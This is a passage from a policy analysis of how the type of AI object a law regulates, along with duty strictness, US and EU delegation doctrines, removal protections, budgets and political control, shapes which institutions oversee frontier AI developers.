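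The weak claim fits the evidence better. It holds that once a legislature has decided on the duties, the object determines the regulators' tasks, and only some institutions can do them. The table lists an attorney general for laws on uses and developers, which mostly punish misconduct or require disclosure. It lists none for laws on products, models or computing power, which usually require someone to test something or decide on a licence. Illinois's audits and SAFE AI's limits on the growth of capabilities also fit, because in each case a new duty for the same companies created new work.

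The weak claim hasn't had a hard test, though. To refute it, a government would have to give a technical job to a body without technical staff and get good results, and few governments would try that on purpose. The empty cells may also reflect the small number of laws. Next year, another state could ask its attorney general to hire engineers and test models.

The cases aren't independent either. New York rewrote its trigger to match California's, Illinois shares much of both laws, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft by the same sponsors. Three state laws that borrow from each other are weaker evidence than three that legislators wrote separately. If all three states had chosen the same institution, they might just have copied it.

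A better test begins in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. The same developers will then have to report many of the same incidents to an emergency office in California and a financial department in New York. Researchers could compare how quickly each office recognises a serious case, whom it asks for help and whether the developer changes anything afterwards. They would have to allow for the different reporting deadlines, since New York may hear about an incident 12 days before California does.

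## What besides the regulated object shapes the institutions?

California and New York regulate the same AI developers through very different offices, so something besides the regulated object must affect the choice of institution. Laws may differ in how much they demand of companies, courts may forbid certain kinds of agency, or a government may lack money and staff. Politicians may also want to control the regulator, or prefer to use one they already have.

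### How strict the duties are

A disclosure law needs little more than an office to receive reports and an enforcer, whether the reports come from banks, AI developers or cloud providers. If a law requires companies to get approval before they act, the government needs people who can examine their proposals and an official who can reject them.

| What the law requires | If it regulates AI in lending | If it regulates frontier models |
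|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An office for reports, and an enforcer | An office for reports, and an enforcer |
| Meeting a standard, with checks afterwards | Examiners who can analyse lending records | Testers who can challenge a developer's results |
| Approval in advance | Examiners who can try out a bank's software before customers depend on it, and an official who can refuse | Testers with secure computers and access to unreleased models, and an official who can refuse |

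The regulated object makes almost no difference in the first row and a large difference in the last, so it matters more as the duties get stricter. This may be why California could send developers' reports to its emergency office. If SB 53 had required approval for each release, that office would have needed a team of model testers.

A law's strictness still leaves some choices about institutions open. Approval requires testers, but they could work for the government or a private body, as the American and European systems for medical devices show.

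The available institutions can also shape what a law requires. A legislature with only a small office available may settle for disclosure because the office couldn't handle anything more. In that case, lack of money would explain both the light duties and the small office.

### What Congress can delegate

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, an agency's reading of an ambiguous law counts in court only as far as it persuades the judge. This is a bigger problem for a law that regulates "frontier models" than for one that regulates loans, because a regulator will have to keep revising what "frontier model" means, while "loan" means much the same as it did twenty years ago.

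Another limit is the "major questions doctrine", which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Courts won't read a law as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a hypothetical example. Congress requires licences for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security update the technical definition, which the bureau bases on a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of AI reaches the same abilities with little computing power, so the bureau adds a test of capabilities. A sceptical court might decide that Congress hadn't clearly authorised such a broad licensing scheme.

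That challenge looks weaker since *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* counts at least five justices who would apply it only if the claimed power is new, transforms the agency's role and has great significance. At least five also treat it as a guide to a law's most natural reading, not as an extra requirement. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) also calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the case.

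On this point, the bureau in the example could reply that its role hadn't changed, since it had licensed frontier models for ten years. An agency that used an old consumer protection law to license training runs couldn't make that argument.

The Constitution also forbids Congress to hand over its power to legislate, but this rule currently limits Congress very little. Congress need only give a federal agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices would like a stricter test. For now, Congress can regulate any of the five objects through a federal agency if it defines the agency's powers clearly.

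### Who can fire the regulator?

Congress now has much less freedom to protect a regulator's members from being fired by the president. For ninety years it could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The Court reasoned that these are executive powers, so the president must be able to fire the people who use them.

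The decision directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect members of other commissions with executive power from removal without cause either. On the same day, the Court upheld that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could hardly claim to have.

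This limit applies whatever the law regulates. A federal commission that licensed developers, recalled AI products or fined lenders would face the same rule, because its members would be using government power against private companies. The rule might not apply to a body that only tested models and published the results. The Court accepted that some offices have no executive power, but didn't say where the boundary lies.

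Congress can still limit a president's influence indirectly by requiring Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a simple majority. But a president with the power to fire officials can undermine these rules too. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and the president's party holds three seats. At least one member from the other party must agree to every decision. If the president fires both members from the other party and the rule counts all five seats, the remaining three can't do anything, including block a dangerous model. If the rule counts only sitting members, the three can act without the other party's agreement.

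*Slaughter* concerns the federal government, so California and New York can still protect their own officials from being fired if their state constitutions allow it. The ruling also gives Congress a new reason to consider private verifiers, since the president can't fire their staff. But the president could fire the federal official who licenses them, which might have much the same effect.

### Why the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission

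EU law limits delegation in a different way, under a doctrine named after the 1958 case *Meroni*. The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had let two outside bodies manage a scheme for scrap metal. The European Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate clearly defined powers, subject to review, but not broad discretion over policy.

The court has since applied this reasoning to modern EU agencies. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions for a ban. In 2024 it ruled on an EU board's rescue plan for Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank. It held that the legally binding decision was the Commission's endorsement of the plan, because the Commission had to take responsibility for the plan's policy choices.

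A separate EU agency could test models, but its legal authority would be weaker if it decided alone which risks were acceptable or when to recall a model. The AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission. If a separate agency were created, the Commission could keep the final decision, as it does for new medicines.

The regulated object affects how much this doctrine matters. The EU's aviation agency can certify aircraft designs itself, with detailed technical standards to guide its decisions. No comparable standards exist for frontier models, so decisions about them involve more discretion. If experts agreed on such standards, the EU could more easily move the AI Office's work to a separate agency, even though the regulated object would be the same.

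### Staff and money

A legislature can give an institution strong legal powers but leave it unable to use them. The bodies that deal with frontier AI differ greatly in powers and resources.

| Body | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, including 36 in its AI safety unit | Can fine them and withdraw models |
| US Commerce Department's AI centre | About $10 million a year | Tests models by agreement |
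| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Tests models by agreement |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Despite its larger budget, the British institute has no more legal power than the American one. The AI Office has the power to withdraw a model but few staff to assess whether it should.

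California's Office of Emergency Services has a much smaller job. If 8 large developers each send a risk summary every three months, the office will receive 32 a year, plus any incident reports. A few specialists could read those but couldn't test the 8 companies' models.

This autumn the American centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI and allowed up to $10 million of that to go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ.

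In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions, including some for specialists in evaluating models and in hacking. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the planned total as $28 million.

In the request, the centre expected to publish 4 evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 5 in 2029 with its existing budget, or 8 and 12 with the increase. Even the larger budget would not cover an agency that had to approve every major release. If 8 developers each made two a year, it would need to evaluate 16. Approval would probably also take more evidence than these evaluations provided, since they were not meant to decide whether a company could sell its product.

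Low government pay makes hiring harder. NIST budgeted between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year for each of the new AI scientists, while Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million. The salaries for all 34 positions come to $4.9 million, enough for about five engineers at that price. Some people will accept less to do public work, but an agency can't count on finding enough of them.

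This can push a government towards private verifiers, which can charge developers and pay market salaries. A government could also collect the money itself. US drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products since 1992. If 8 frontier developers each paid $5 million a year, the fees would total $40 million, four times what the centre receives now. The regulated object makes such fees more practical, because it is much easier to collect $5 million from each of 8 rich companies than $1,000 from each of 40,000 small ones. But the agency would then depend on the industry for its income.

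### Who controls the testers?

The Commerce Department's centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

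On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and since August Congress had been asking why. A few months earlier, NIST had used the number of published evaluations to measure what the centre's extra money would achieve.

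The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It didn't explain who decides what the centre may publish.

Critics worry that officials could change or hold back findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because the White House can make other departments cooperate in a way a small office at NIST can't, but it also has more political reasons to suppress a bad test result. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

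Other institutions also have direct ties to political leaders. The EU's AI Office belongs to the Commission, Britain's institute is part of a government department, and the governor appoints the head of California's emergency office. The American centre's ties are more worrying because they are informal and it has stopped publishing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has interfered.

Independence would matter more if the centre's tests decided which models companies could sell. A politically convenient finding could then allow the sale of a dangerous model or punish a company the president disliked. Under *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop the president from firing the head of such a regulator. Congress could still require the centre to publish its methods and results by a fixed date, with exceptions for secrets that would help attackers. The president could fire the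 director for publishing an unwelcome result, but would find it harder to hide the result.

### Building on the agencies that exist

Kelly (2024), in *Paths to an AI Agency*, examines how the United States created several agencies, including the four below, and finds that governments usually build new agencies out of existing units. Large agencies are harder to create than small ones, even with strong public support, and can cause confusion if their scope is unclear. Small agencies tend to have specific jobs. Many agencies are created after an obvious crisis, sometimes following years of campaigning.

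| Agency | How the government created it |
|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, 1970 | President Nixon combined pollution programmes from several departments |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2018 | Congress reorganised an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security |
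| Space Bureau, 2023 | The Federal Communications Commission split up its own international bureau |

An existing agency has offices, lawyers, a payroll and some legal powers, so a legislature can get results sooner by extending it. Members of Congress have another reason to extend existing agencies, because their committees oversee particular agencies and gain influence when those agencies grow. The Department of Homeland Security shows how reluctant committees are to give up that influence. Congress created the department in 2002, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

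The same incentives could help explain why so many proposals for frontier AI rely on the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee could strengthen an office it already supervised, whereas it would have had to win over many other committees to create a new department.

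When a law's duties are light, existing institutions can matter more than the regulated object in determining who does the work, because almost any competent office can receive reports. They have less influence when the work is technical. Congress didn't have to give model testing to NIST, but NIST already did measurement work and employed computer scientists. A department without such people would have had to hire or borrow them.

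An existing agency also keeps its old mission when it takes on new work. NIST has traditionally worked with companies that take part voluntarily, which would be harder if it could also block their products. The Commerce Department also promotes American business. According to NIST's budget request, the centre's extra money would be used to speed up the global adoption of American AI and to test models for security threats. An official told to do both might hesitate to publish a finding that would make an American company lose foreign customers.

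Congress has dealt with such a conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that the promotion was weakening the regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the regulated object, the reactors, had not changed. The new regulator began with many of the old commission's staff.
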